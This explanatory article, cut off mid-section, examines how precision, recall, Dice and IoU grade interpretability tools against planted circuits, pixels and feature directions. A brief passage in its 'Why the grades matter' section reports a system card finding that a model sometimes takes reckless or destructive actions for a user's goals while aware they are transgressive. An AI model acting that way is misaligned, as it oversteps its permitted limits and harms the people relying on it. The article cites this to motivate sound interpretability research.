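# Choosing overlap metrics for grading interpretability localization against planted ground truth

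## What is graded, and the basic overlap scores

Interpretability research studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A network's behavior comes from millions or billions of learned numbers, and researchers use many interpretability tools to narrow down where among those numbers, or where in the input, a particular behavior comes from. A *localization claim* is a tool's output marking certain input regions, network components or directions in the network's internal activity as responsible. An ordinary network has no known correct answer to check such a claim against, so researchers also build test cases in which they put the responsible elements in place themselves. Those elements are the *planted reference*, and an *overlap metric* is a number that measures how well the localization claim agrees with them.

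The same metrics have long been used in image segmentation, the task of outlining an object such as a tumor in a scan, and researchers there have cataloged their weaknesses. Taha and Hanbury (2015), in *Metrics for evaluating 3D medical image segmentation*, analyzed 20 metrics. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, drew on a consortium of 62 experts and listed 37 sources of misleading scores. Only some of these weaknesses matter for interpretability, because a set of connections inside a network is not an image.

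### Three kinds of localization claim

**Input regions.** A heatmap, or attribution map, scores each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to the network's output. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) describes a classifier that looks for tumors in X-rays. If every training image with a tumor also has a small cross at the bottom, the network learns to look for the cross. A heatmap that highlights the cross is then correct, but a user who expects to see the tumor will judge it bad. To get a case with a known answer, Domeniconi and colleagues pasted simple shapes onto crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes and drew the backgrounds for all six classes of shape from the same pool. The background gives no hint of the class, so the shape's pixels are the reference.

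The right region can also depend on the network's task. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used rendered scenes of three to ten objects and questions about them. For a question about the color of one object, the reference is that object's pixels, but a different question about the same picture can have a different reference.

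**Circuits.** Researchers often treat a network as a graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads, which move information between words, and its edges carry one component's output to another. A circuit is a subgraph said to carry out a task. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) studied the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the language model GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. Their search algorithm, ACDC, tries removing edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough. It kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, all of which were in a circuit that other researchers had already worked out by hand for this behavior.

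A circuit found by hand may be incomplete. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 small transformers to implement circuits chosen in advance.

**Feature directions.** At any moment, the activity in one layer of a network is a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. A common hypothesis is that each concept corresponds to a direction in that space. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the activity as a few active units, called latents, each with its own direction. The claim being graded is that a latent's direction is one the original network uses. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests this without a language model. It generates artificial activity by adding up directions from a list of 16,384, in a space of only 768 dimensions, then checks whether the autoencoder recovers them. Some directions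 depend on others, much as "golden retriever" applies only where "dog" does.

### Counting hits and errors

Basic overlap scores treat the tool's answer and the planted reference as two sets drawn from the same pool of candidates. Each candidate falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is in both sets. A false positive (FP) is in the tool's answer but not in the reference, and a false negative (FN) is in the reference but not in the answer. A true negative (TN) is in neither. The candidates can be edges as well as pixels. Conmy and colleagues label each edge as inside or outside the reference circuit and treat circuit discovery as a yes-or-no classification of edges.

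Take a network with 10,000 edges, of which an experimenter has planted 100. A tool returns 120 edges, and 80 of them are correct. That gives 80 true positives, 40 false positives, 20 false negatives and 9,860 true negatives. Four scores follow from these counts:

| Score | Other names | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 120 = 0.67 |
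| Recall | sensitivity, true positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
| Dice | F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 160 / 220 = 0.73 |
| IoU | intersection over union, Jaccard index | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 80 / 140 = 0.57 |

Precision is the share of the edges returned by the tool that were planted, and recall is the share of the planted edges that the tool found. Either score is easy to raise on its own. A tool that returns all 10,000 edges has a recall of 1, and a tool that returns only the edge it is most confident in may well have a precision of 1. All 68 edges that ACDC kept were in the hand-made circuit, so its precision was perfect, but precision doesn't measure how much of the circuit those edges covered.

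Dice and IoU combine the two kinds of error in one number. Dice is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either of them is low:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \cdot 0.667 \cdot 0.80}{0.667 + 0.80} = 0.73$$

IoU uses the same three counts, and each of the two scores fixes the other:

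$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{Dice}}{2 - \text{Dice}} = \frac{0.727}{1.273} = 0.57$$

IoU is therefore always the lower of the two, except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. (Taha and Hanbury give this formula but mistakenly call the Jaccard index the larger one.) IoU rises whenever Dice rises, so the two rank any pair of answers to the same test case in the same order, and a paper that reports both measures the same thing twice. For example, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) grades heatmaps by IoU, pixel F1 and pixel accuracy. Its new method stands out from the baselines on both IoU and F1, but the F1 result adds little to the IoU result.

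Pixel accuracy, the share of all pixels that the heatmap classifies correctly, separated the methods less because true negatives dominate the score whenever the reference is a small part of the whole. In the 10,000-edge network, for example, the tool's accuracy is (80 + 9,860) / 10,000 = 0.994, while a tool that returns nothing gets 0.990. Precision, recall, Dice and IoU all leave out true negatives.

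A metric's name does not reliably identify the formula a paper used. Reinke and colleagues trace one confusion to a 2018 competition in outlining cells, whose organizers used "precision" for TP / (TP + FP + FN), which is the formula for IoU. Later influential papers adopted the usage. In the worked example, it would change the reported precision from 0.67 to 0.57 even though the tool's answer stayed the same.

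The counts can also show more than the headline score. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares circuit-finding algorithms on indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 Small has to choose the right one of two names to complete a sentence. The reference is again a circuit that people worked out by hand, here a list of attention heads. The three best-matching algorithms had an IoU of 0.43 to 0.50 and a recall of 0.60 to 0.67. These ranges match what we would see if each algorithm listed as many heads as the reference. False positives and false negatives would then be equal in number, precision would equal recall, and IoU would be recall / (2 − recall), which gives 0.43 for 0.60 and 0.50 for 0.67. In that case, IoU and recall give the same information, and an IoU of 0.43 means that six in ten of the listed heads were right, although the score may suggest that fewer than half were.

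Knowing which kind of error dominates also helps. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) scores three methods on 16 InterpBench networks by structural Hamming distance, the number of wrong edges (FP + FN). Missed edges made up about 81%, 75% and 72% of the three methods' errors. The worked example, by contrast, has 40 spurious edges and 20 missed ones. A researcher who wants a short list of edges to inspect by hand could tolerate many missed edges, but they are the worse error for someone who has to rule out that any other part of the network contributes.

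### What counts as one element

All of these scores depend on the unit of counting, which the experimenter chooses, so scores for nodes should not be compared directly with scores for edges. Suppose a tool names a single node with 50 outgoing edges, ten of them planted. Counting nodes gives one hit and no false positives, for a precision of 1, while counting edges gives ten hits and 40 false positives, for a precision of 0.2. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) treat including a node as including all its outgoing edges in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They suggest that this is why methods that pick whole nodes did poorly in their comparison.

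A heatmap is a grid of scores, so it must be converted to a set of pixels before its overlap can be measured. Arras and colleagues describe the common practice of cutting the heatmap at a threshold and computing the IoU of what remains with the object's outline or bounding box. The grade therefore depends on the threshold. They object that IoU favors heatmaps that cover the whole object, even though the network may have relied on only part of it.

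For learned features, the elements being graded may be samples of activity rather than directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with the closest planted direction and then compare when the two are active. A true positive is a sample in which both the latent and its planted direction are active, and a false positive is one in which only the latent is. Precision, recall and F1 keep their formulas, but they now measure how well the latent's timing matches that of the planted direction. How closely the directions themselves match is a separate measurement.

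### Why the grades matter

A field judges which methods count as progress by their benchmark scores. Reinke and colleagues warn that a badly chosen metric can rank an unsuitable algorithm first and steer further research toward it. They also found that 24% of 138 biomedical image-analysis competitions based their choice of metric on common practice. In interpretability, Mueller and colleagues set up public leaderboards with the stated aims of driving progress and telling users of interpretability tools which methods are best. Gupta and colleagues scored methods against a known answer and found that ACDC clearly beat a rival, subnetwork probing on nodes (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier tests on hand-made circuits had given a much less clear result.

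Researchers then apply these methods to models where the ground truth is unknown. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes attribution graphs, which are circuit diagrams for single prompts, and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools in its alignment assessment. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Overlap scores can't check this finding because no one planted the awareness, so confidence in it has to come partly from how the methods perform where the answer is known.

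Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. An autoencoder that fails on data built to suit it is unlikely to work on a real language model, while one that passes may still fail there. This is a sensible way to use planted cases, but it depends heavily on the metric. If the metric scores a working method too low, researchers drop it. A score that is too high is probably worse, because researchers then apply a faulty method to real models, where its errors are much harder to catch.

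### When a segmentation failure carries over

Reinke and colleagues argue that the failures they list generalize across imaging methods and fields of application. All of those fields use images, so extending the argument to circuits or feature directions takes a further step. Taha and Hanbury provide most of that step. Overlap scores depend only on the four counts, and of the metric families they review, only the distance-based ones use an element's location. This suggests that failures that follow from counting set members apply to any set, while failures that depend on distance or shape apply only where the elements have a meaningful distance or connectivity.

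One way to apply the test is to imagine shuffling all the candidates, moving the tool's answer and the reference together, so that the four counts stay the same. A failure that remains after the shuffle comes from counting and affects edges as readily as pixels. One such failure is the sensitivity of scores to small targets. Missing one planted edge lowers recall by 0.01 if there are 100 and by 0.20 if there are five, wherever the edge lies.

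The Dice score doesn't distinguish a near miss from a distant one. Two thin lines that run side by side without touching score zero, and so do two lines in opposite corners of the image. This is a real defect for pixels, because the first answer is almost right. It may not be a defect for attention heads, because their numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Head 4 is no closer to head 3 than head 11 is, so a tool that names head 4 instead of head 3 is as wrong as one that names head 11.

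Circuits do have connectivity, though, and recall doesn't measure it. In the worked example, recall is 0.80 whether the 20 missed edges include the only links between the input and the rest of the circuit or all lie on side branches. Blood vessel segmentation has the same problem, since a few missing pixels can cut a branch in two. Feature directions have no boundaries or branches, but the angle between two directions shows how close they are. A latent ten degrees from a planted direction has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it, but a score that only records whether the two are identical would treat it like a latent at a right angle.

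## How ground truth is planted and how far it can be trusted

Precision, recall, Dice and IoU all measure agreement with the planted reference, whether or not that reference is correct. If a network relies on something other than what the experimenter planted, a tool that finds the real cause gets a low score that is indistinguishable from a bad tool's. The risk depends on how the experimenter built the test case.

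### Planting a cue in images

The simplest way is to control the training data. An experimenter generates images in which a known patch decides the label, trains an ordinary classifier on them and takes the patch's pixels as the reference. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, did this with T and L shapes on noisy backgrounds. In most of their tasks, each image of 64 × 64 pixels is a weighted sum:

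$$\text{image} = \alpha \cdot \text{shape} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{background}$$

The number α sets how clearly the shape stands out. In the easiest task, a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other. Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images per task and counted a classifier as having learned the task if it reached 80% accuracy on new images.

The backgrounds have no relation to the label, so a classifier that does much better than guessing must use at least some of the shapes' pixels. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may rely on only some of these planted pixels, which would be as correct as using them all.

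### Compiling a program into a transformer

Training still determines the inside of the network when only the images are controlled, so controlling them provides no reference for a circuit. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) avoids training by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. One kind of instruction changes the value at each position separately, as MLP layers do. The other selects certain positions and averages a value over them, as an attention head does.

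One of their examples calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. (Tokens are the units of text that a model reads.) For the input y, x, z, x, w, the output is 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4. The program first marks each token with a 1 if it is an x and a 0 if it isn't, then averages the marks over all positions up to the current one. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

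1. It traces the program as a graph that runs from the tokens and their positions to the output.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. It translates each instruction on its own into an MLP block or an attention head.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, in an order that suits both the program and the transformer's alternating attention and MLP layers.
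5. It gives every variable its own directions in the *residual stream*, the shared list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, and joins the parts together.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The result has two attention layers and two MLP layers. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing and are there only because the architecture requires one of each in every block. The experimenter can get the reference directly from the program.

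But compiled networks are unrealistic. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of the weights and activations in them are zero, and that each feature has its own direction, whereas features in trained networks are thought to share directions. A tool that succeeds on a compiled network may therefore fail on a trained one.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

InterpBench is a compromise between the two. For 85 of its 86 networks, Gupta and colleagues start from a Tracr network and train a new transformer to work the same way. They assign each active part of the Tracr network to a component in the same layer of the new one, choosing attention heads at random. The new networks have up to four heads per layer, while Tracr usually needs one or two, so some heads have no role.

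The training relies on *interchange interventions*. The network runs on one input, the base, but one component's activation is overwritten with the value it would have on another input, the source. Take y, x, z, x, w as the base and x, x, x, x, x as the source. If the program's marks come from the source, all five marks are 1 and the output becomes 1 at every position. The new network should give the same output when the component assigned to the marks takes its activation from the source. The first loss penalizes any difference:

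$$L_{\text{interchange}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(P(b;\, v \leftarrow s),\; N(b;\, \pi(v) \leftarrow s)\big)$$

Here P(b; v ← s) is the compiled program's output on base b when variable v takes its value from source s. N is the new network, and π(v) is the component assigned to v.

This loss never touches the components that have no role, so they are free to do part of the work. Gupta and colleagues found that they often did. Their remedy is a second loss, the *strictness loss*, which swaps the activation of a component u that has no role and penalizes any departure from the correct output y:

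$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N(b;\, u \leftarrow s)\big)$$

A third loss penalizes wrong outputs when nothing is swapped. The 16 main networks trained until they passed both kinds of swap on every validation example. Their weights also look much more like an ordinary network's than Tracr weights do. On the x-fraction task, the KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) from an ordinary network's weights was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the Tracr network.

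### Three things a reference can mean

A reference can mark the pixels that determine the label in the data, the pixels the designer intended the network to use, or the pixels the trained network uses. These three sets can differ.

Suppose a designer adds a 100-pixel square to every positive image and no negative ones. The image software also leaves a 50-pixel stamp in the corner of every positive image, and the designer doesn't notice. Both cues predict the label perfectly, and the network learns only the stamp. Tool A correctly highlights the stamp. Tool B doesn't use the network and outlines the most prominent object, the square.

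| Reference | Pixels | IoU of tool A (stamp) | IoU of tool B (square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the label in the data | 150 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| What the designer intended | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| What the network uses | 50 | 1 | 0 |

The correct tool scores zero against the designer's reference. Adding the stamp to the reference isn't enough, because tool B still scores higher by outlining the larger cue. To find out what the network uses, the designer has to test it on images with only the stamp and images with only the square, and check which ones it classifies as positive.

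Careful benchmarks can have redundant cues too. In the easiest task of Clark and colleagues, the T and the L never appear together, so a missing T indicates the label as well as an L does. They therefore include both locations in the reference for every image. But a network could solve the task by checking only the top left corner, and a tool that correctly showed this would find only about half of the reference. Their XOR task avoids this problem because an accurate network has to use both shapes. Both appear in every image, each either added to or subtracted from the background, and the label depends on whether the two match, so neither shape predicts the label on its own.

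The same problem affects graph neural networks, which take graphs such as molecules as input. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) discusses pitfalls that Faber and colleagues described in 2021. Several patterns in a graph may produce the same label, and the network may have learned a different one from the reference. A network that predicts poorly may not use the planted pattern. Some references are also so easy to match that picking a node or edge at random recovers them. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph networks, also warns that it isn't always clear whether the network used the ground truth.

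One planted pattern in these tests is a "house", a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the whole house, the square alone and the triangle alone each lead to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. The network may therefore not need the whole house to make its prediction.

Agarwal and colleagues address this by listing every valid reference and scoring a tool against the one it matches best. For example, in a dataset of molecules that do or don't cause mutations, carbon rings with an NH₂ group and carbon rings with an NO₂ group are both valid explanations, so a tool can name either without losing marks. But if a molecule contains both patterns and the network responds only to NH₂, a tool that names NO₂ also gets full marks. If the network responds to both, and the patterns are separate and equally large, a tool that correctly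 reports both gets an IoU of only 0.5 because it is compared with one pattern at a time.

### Suppressor variables

A reference can also leave out inputs that help the network predict the target. Suppose one pixel contains the signal y plus the lighting d, so x₁ = y + d, and a background pixel contains only the lighting, so x₂ = d. The background pixel alone contains no information about y, but the best prediction of y is x₁ − x₂, because the subtraction removes the lighting. An input like x₂ is called a *suppressor variable*. Its weight can be larger than the signal pixel's. If the background pixel records only a tenth of the lighting, so that x₂ = 0.1d, the best prediction becomes x₁ − 10x₂.

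Clark and colleagues summarize the earlier work on this. Wilming and colleagues (2022) found that popular attribution methods gave significant importance to suppressors even in linear models. In a 2023 follow-up, they proved with a two-variable example that this importance can be arbitrarily high. The best explanations in the 2022 study came from methods based on Haufe and colleagues (2014), which score each input by how it varies with the model's prediction instead of how heavily the model weights it. In the lighting example, the prediction equals y. If the lighting is unrelated to the signal, x₂ doesn't vary with y, so its score is zero.

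Clark and colleagues create suppressors in their images by smoothing the background noise so that nearby pixels resemble one another. A network can then use the pixels beside a shape to estimate the background underneath the shape and subtract it. They count an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the label or the designer linked it to the label, so they treat any importance given to a suppressor as a false positive.

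This rule is reasonable for finding which parts of an image carry information about the label, but it doesn't suit a localization claim, which is about what the network uses. Changing x₂ changes the output x₁ − x₂ just as much as changing x₁ does, so a tool that marks both is right about the network. To grade such a claim fairly, an experimenter would have to test by ablation which background pixels matter and add them to the reference.

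### References that depend on the ablation

For circuits, even knowing all the weights doesn't settle what the reference should be. Conmy and colleagues tried their ACDC algorithm on a Tracr network that calculates the fraction of x's. ACDC did poorly when they replaced activations with values from another input, but it recovered the circuit perfectly at any threshold above zero when they used zeros instead.

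Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, traced the difference to a single connection, from the input to the attention head that does the averaging. The head uses this connection only for the position of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the activation with one from another input (*resample ablation*) changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the connection becomes essential.

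Conmy and colleagues graded tools that searched by resampling against the zero-ablation circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that resampling requires, ACDC and edge-based versions of two other algorithms all recovered it perfectly. The tools had seemed to fail because the reference and the search defined the circuit differently. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't define a correct circuit. The experimenter also has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task. Their evidence comes from two tiny networks, but the explanation applies to any component whose activation is the same for every input.

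InterpBench's reference circuits have the same weakness. Gupta and colleagues ablated the nodes of their 16 main networks one at a time. Under resample and mean ablation, nodes outside the planted circuit had almost no effect, and the most influential one changed 9% of the outputs. Under zero ablation, at least one outside node had an effect in half of the networks. In a network that subtracts the fraction of closing tokens from the fraction of opening tokens, zeroing the median outside node changed 75% of the outputs. In a spam detector, zeroing any single planted node changed no outputs, while zeroing one outside node changed 10% of them.

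The strictness loss explains most of this. It penalizes an outside node only if swapping its activation changes the output, so it doesn't penalize a node that always contributes the same amount. Zeroing the node removes that constant amount, which can change the output. Gupta and colleagues say that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, but they add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Either way, the planted circuits are much safer references for grading a tool that uses resample or mean ablation than one that uses zero ablation.

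Gupta and colleagues also mean-ablated all the outside nodes together, and accuracy fell below 90% in nine of the 16 networks. In the x-fraction network, whose outputs run from 0 to 1, accuracy was zero when outputs within 0.05 of the original counted as correct, and only 84% when the tolerance was 0.25. Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating many nodes at once pushes the network into unfamiliar states. Small effects may also add up, since ten nodes that each shift the output by 0.03 would all pass the test individually but could shift it by 0.3 together. The strictness loss for these networks swapped only one outside node at a time. For 69 later networks, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random half of the outside nodes together, to stop them from serving as backups for one another.

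The planted circuits are also valid only down to the level of whole heads. A head has separate query, key and value inputs, and training didn't control which of these carries the computation. Gupta and colleagues therefore convert each tool's output to whole heads before scoring it, so a tool isn't penalized for selecting the wrong input of the right head.

References that people worked out by hand are even less reliable. Conmy and colleagues concede that theirs probably include superfluous edges and miss more important ones. Their reference for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small has 1,041 edges. When Gupta and colleagues measured the effects of the model's nodes on this task, some nodes outside the circuit mattered more than some inside it. The first MLP layer changed the output 99.9% of the time, but the original study of the circuit left it out. The reference also omits this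 layer, so a tool that reports it is marked as having a false positive.

### Edges that matter only at some positions

A transformer applies the same components at every token, but a component can be important at one token and irrelevant at another. In the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", an edge might matter at the "17" and nowhere else. A reference that lists the edge without a position implies that it belongs to the circuit at every token.

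*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows two errors that can occur when a tool ignores token position. Many tools add up an edge's estimated effects over all positions. If the effect is 100 at one token and −100 at another, the sum is zero, and the edge ranks below one with effects of 1 and 3. The tool then misses an important edge, which lowers recall. Summing also ranks an edge with an effect of 2 at a single token below one with 1.5 at each of two tokens. This favors edges with small effects in many places and lowers precision.

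They measured both problems in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. Cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when they applied the same method to different subsets of the data. For the second problem, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%. When the task was to complete a range of years, circuits with positions were as faithful as circuits without them and used orders of magnitude fewer edges.

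These measurements are about tools, but a reference without positions is just as imprecise. To compare it with a position-aware answer, the experimenter has to either drop the positions from the answer or assume that every edge in the reference matters at every position. InterpBench assigns roles to whole heads and MLPs, so its references don't have positions either.

### Does planting make the answer unique?

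So far, we have assumed that the network uses one particular circuit, even if the reference describes it badly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) question this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call an explanation *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard, and they tested identifiability on networks small enough to check exhaustively.

One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in it with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits gave perfect results. Each of these could be read as a set of logic gates in 536 different ways on average. They also searched the network for places where each of two candidate algorithms might be running. Both algorithms fit perfectly, and there were 159 such placements in all.

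The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five neurons. In the last few layers of a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits. Such counts can exaggerate the ambiguity, because adding an idle connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. But Méloux and colleagues judge that most of their explanations for the XOR network are incompatible with one another. A tool that returns a valid circuit other than the planted one can get a poor overlap score.

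Planting a circuit shows that at least one valid explanation exists, but not that there is only one. The interchange loss can't rule out other explanations, because Méloux and colleagues tested algorithms with the same kind of swap and found two that passed perfectly in a single network.

The strictness loss requires more than the test the 85 circuits passed, which showed that each circuit worked on its own but not whether the deleted parts mattered in the full network. If a network contains two copies of the same mechanism, both pass that test. In an InterpBench network, swapping activations in the planted copy has to change the output as the program predicts, while swapping any single activation in the other copy has to leave the output unchanged. The second copy might still work on its own, but it no longer controls the output. Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest a similar standard,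 that an explanation should give a causal justification for leaving components out.

So planting answers the objection in part. It largely settles which nodes control the output, if the tool resamples activations one node at a time, but not what happens inside a head or when many nodes outside the circuit change together. InterpBench may also leave more ambiguity than necessary because each of its networks performs only one task. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several tasks at once, up to about four. They studied small networks with ordinary training, so their result may not hold for InterpBench.

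Compiled networks provide more reliable ground truth. Tracr gives each variable its own directions and leaves the unused layers empty, so a competing localization is unlikely once the experimenter has chosen an ablation. Planted images provide the least reliable ground truth, because ordinary training decides which of the available cues the network uses and where it processes them.

### How reference errors change precision and recall

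Let U be the set of elements that the network uses and R the reference. A perfect tool returns exactly U, and its scores are:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|U \cap R|}{|U|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|U \cap R|}{|R|}$$

Elements missing from the reference therefore lower the tool's precision, and extra ones lower its recall. Suppose a network uses 100 edges, and a hand-made reference lists 90 of them plus 20 that don't matter. A tool that returns exactly the 100 used edges gets a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.82 and a Dice score of 0.86. A tool that reproduces the reference, including its mistakes, gets 1 on all three. ACDC could well repeat mistakes in the reference circuits, because it automates the kind of patching experiment that people used to find those circuits by hand.

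For each defect, the table applies the formulas to a tool whose answer is correct by the tool's own definition. The x-fraction program has four connections if each head counts as one node, and resampling makes one of them unnecessary.

| Defect in the reference | Example | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes unused elements | The network uses the 3 triangle nodes of a 5-node house | 1 | 0.60 |
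| Omits suppressors | The network uses 100 planted pixels and 25 background pixels | 0.80 | 1 |
| Names the wrong redundant cue | The reference is the square, but the network uses the stamp | 0 | 0 |
| Comes from zero ablation, while the tool resamples | x-fraction program | 1 | 0.75 |
| Comes from resampling, while the tool uses zero ablation | x-fraction program | 0.75 | 1 |
| Marks an edge at every position | The edge matters at 1 of 12 tokens | 1 | 0.08 |
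| Is one of several valid circuits | Two valid 10-edge circuits share 6 edges, and the tool returns the other one | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The scores alone can't separate these cases from real errors by the tool, but comparing several tools can give a hint. If tools that work in different ways all miss the same planted elements, or all report the same element outside the reference, the experimenter should ablate those elements to check whether the network uses them.

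## Dice and intersection over union: what set overlap cannot show

Even with a perfect reference, a Dice or IoU score can mislead, because it depends only on the numbers of hits, extra elements and missed elements. The most thorough catalog of what this loses comes from medical imaging. Reinke and colleagues compiled it by the Delphi method, in which experts answer rounds of questionnaires until they agree. The experts answered four surveys, and other researchers sent suggestions through social media. The group then searched the research literature for each pitfall and found only 68% of them.

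The 37 sources of error fall into three categories. The first is treating the task as the wrong type of problem, such as grading tumor outlines when the user wants a tumor count. The second is choosing a metric that doesn't suit the user's needs, the targets, the data or the form of the output. The third is applying a suitable metric badly, for example by ranking algorithms on differences too small to matter.

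Most of the illustrations are small constructed examples, which show that a failure can happen but not how often it changes a real comparison. The examples that rely only on counting apply equally well if edges replace pixels.

### Two names for one measurement

Dice and IoU share every failure in this section because each score determines the other. Let I be the number of elements in both sets and U the number in at least one of them. Adding the sizes of the two sets counts the shared elements twice, so the sum is U + I. Writing D for Dice and J for IoU, which is I / U:

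$$D = \frac{2I}{U + I} = \frac{2(I/U)}{1 + I/U} = \frac{2J}{1 + J}$$

The curve D = 2J / (1 + J), where D is Dice and J is IoU, has a slope of 2 / (1 + J)², which is always positive. The two scores therefore rank tools identically on a single case, and reporting both adds no information. The gap between them is largest when J is 0.41 and D is 0.59, so a paper that reports Dice can seem to have much better results than one that reports IoU. Readers can convert one score to the other before comparing results, but this works only for single cases, not for averages.

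Using both Dice and IoU does harm when a ranking combines several metrics. Suppose a competition adds up each tool's ranks on Dice, IoU and a boundary distance. Tool A comes first on both overlap scores and second on distance, and tool B does the reverse. A's ranks sum to 4 and B's to 5, so A wins, but with only one overlap score they would tie. Reinke and colleagues found that in three of 138 competitions, organizers had unknowingly ranked entrants on two versions of the same metric.

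### Small circuits and thin regions

Suppose a tool misses one edge of a planted circuit and reports one wrong edge. If the circuit has eight edges, the tool has seven hits and a Dice score of 14 / 16 = 0.875. If the circuit has 200 edges, the same two mistakes give 398 / 400 = 0.995. In general, a tool that replaces k of n planted edges with wrong ones gets:

$$D = 1 - \frac{k}{n} \qquad J = \frac{n - k}{n + k}$$

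*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) describes how, in imaging, two outlines that differ by one pixel get almost the same Dice score on a large structure and very different scores on a small one. Experts often disagree about an outline by more than a pixel, so the score for a small structure partly reflects who drew the reference. This objection is weaker for a planted circuit, because the experimenter knows its edges, but it applies fully to circuits that people worked out by hand.

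Dice reasonably penalizes the eight-edge case more, since one replaced edge in eight is a larger share than one in 200. But comparing scores across circuits can be misleading. A tool that replaces 20 of 200 edges makes 40 mistakes and scores 0.90, while the tool that makes two mistakes on the eight-edge circuit scores 0.875. A researcher who has to check every discrepancy by hand would much prefer the tool with two. Publishing the raw counts next to the score solves this.

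For heatmaps, the width of the planted region can matter more than its area. *Localization of Candidate Kikuchi Regions in RHEED Images* (2026), a study of faint bands in electron-diffraction images, gives the IoU of two long strips of equal width w when one lies a distance δ to the side of the other:

$$J = \frac{w - \delta}{w + \delta}$$

If a heatmap has the same shape as a planted strip of width w but is shifted d pixels across that width, its IoU is (w − d)/(w + d), whatever the strip's length. This is the formula for k wrong edges in n, with width in place of the number of edges. A two-pixel shift gives an IoU of 0.33 on a bar 4 pixels wide and 0.82 on a square 20 pixels wide, even if the bar is 200 pixels long and so has twice as many pixels as the square. Small shifts arise easily when a method scores a coarse grid and then enlarges it to the size of the image. Planting thin shapes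 therefore tests precise alignment as well as localization.

A difference in size between the two sets also limits IoU, which can't exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. *The Validation Gap* (2025) compares pairs of circuits that detect arithmetic errors in language models. In one model the two circuits had an IoU of only 0.20, but 92% of the smaller circuit's edges were also in the larger one. These figures imply that the larger circuit had about 4.5 times as many edges, which limits the IoU to about 0.22, so 0.20 was close to the maximum even though it looks like a poor match.

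The same limit applies to tools that return as many edges as the user asks for. If the user asks for 1,000 edges and the planted circuit has 100, even a perfect ranking gets an IoU of 0.10. Dividing the overlap by the smaller set, as *The Validation Gap* does in its second score, removes the limit, but then a tool that returns one correct edge and nothing else scores 1. It is better to report the highest IoU that the chosen size allows.

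### Returning too much is safer than returning too little

Take a planted circuit of 100 edges. A tool that finds 50 of them and nothing else gets a Dice score of 100 / 150 = 0.67. A tool that finds all 100 and adds 50 wrong ones gets 200 / 250 = 0.80. Both make 50 errors. For m errors of one kind and n planted edges, the scores are:

$$D_{\text{missed}} = 1 - \frac{m}{2n - m} \qquad D_{\text{added}} = 1 - \frac{m}{2n + m}$$

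Missing m planted edges and including m extra ones lower the score by almost the same amount when m is small, but the difference grows with m. If the planted set has 100 edges, 100 extra edges lower the score as much as 50 missed ones.

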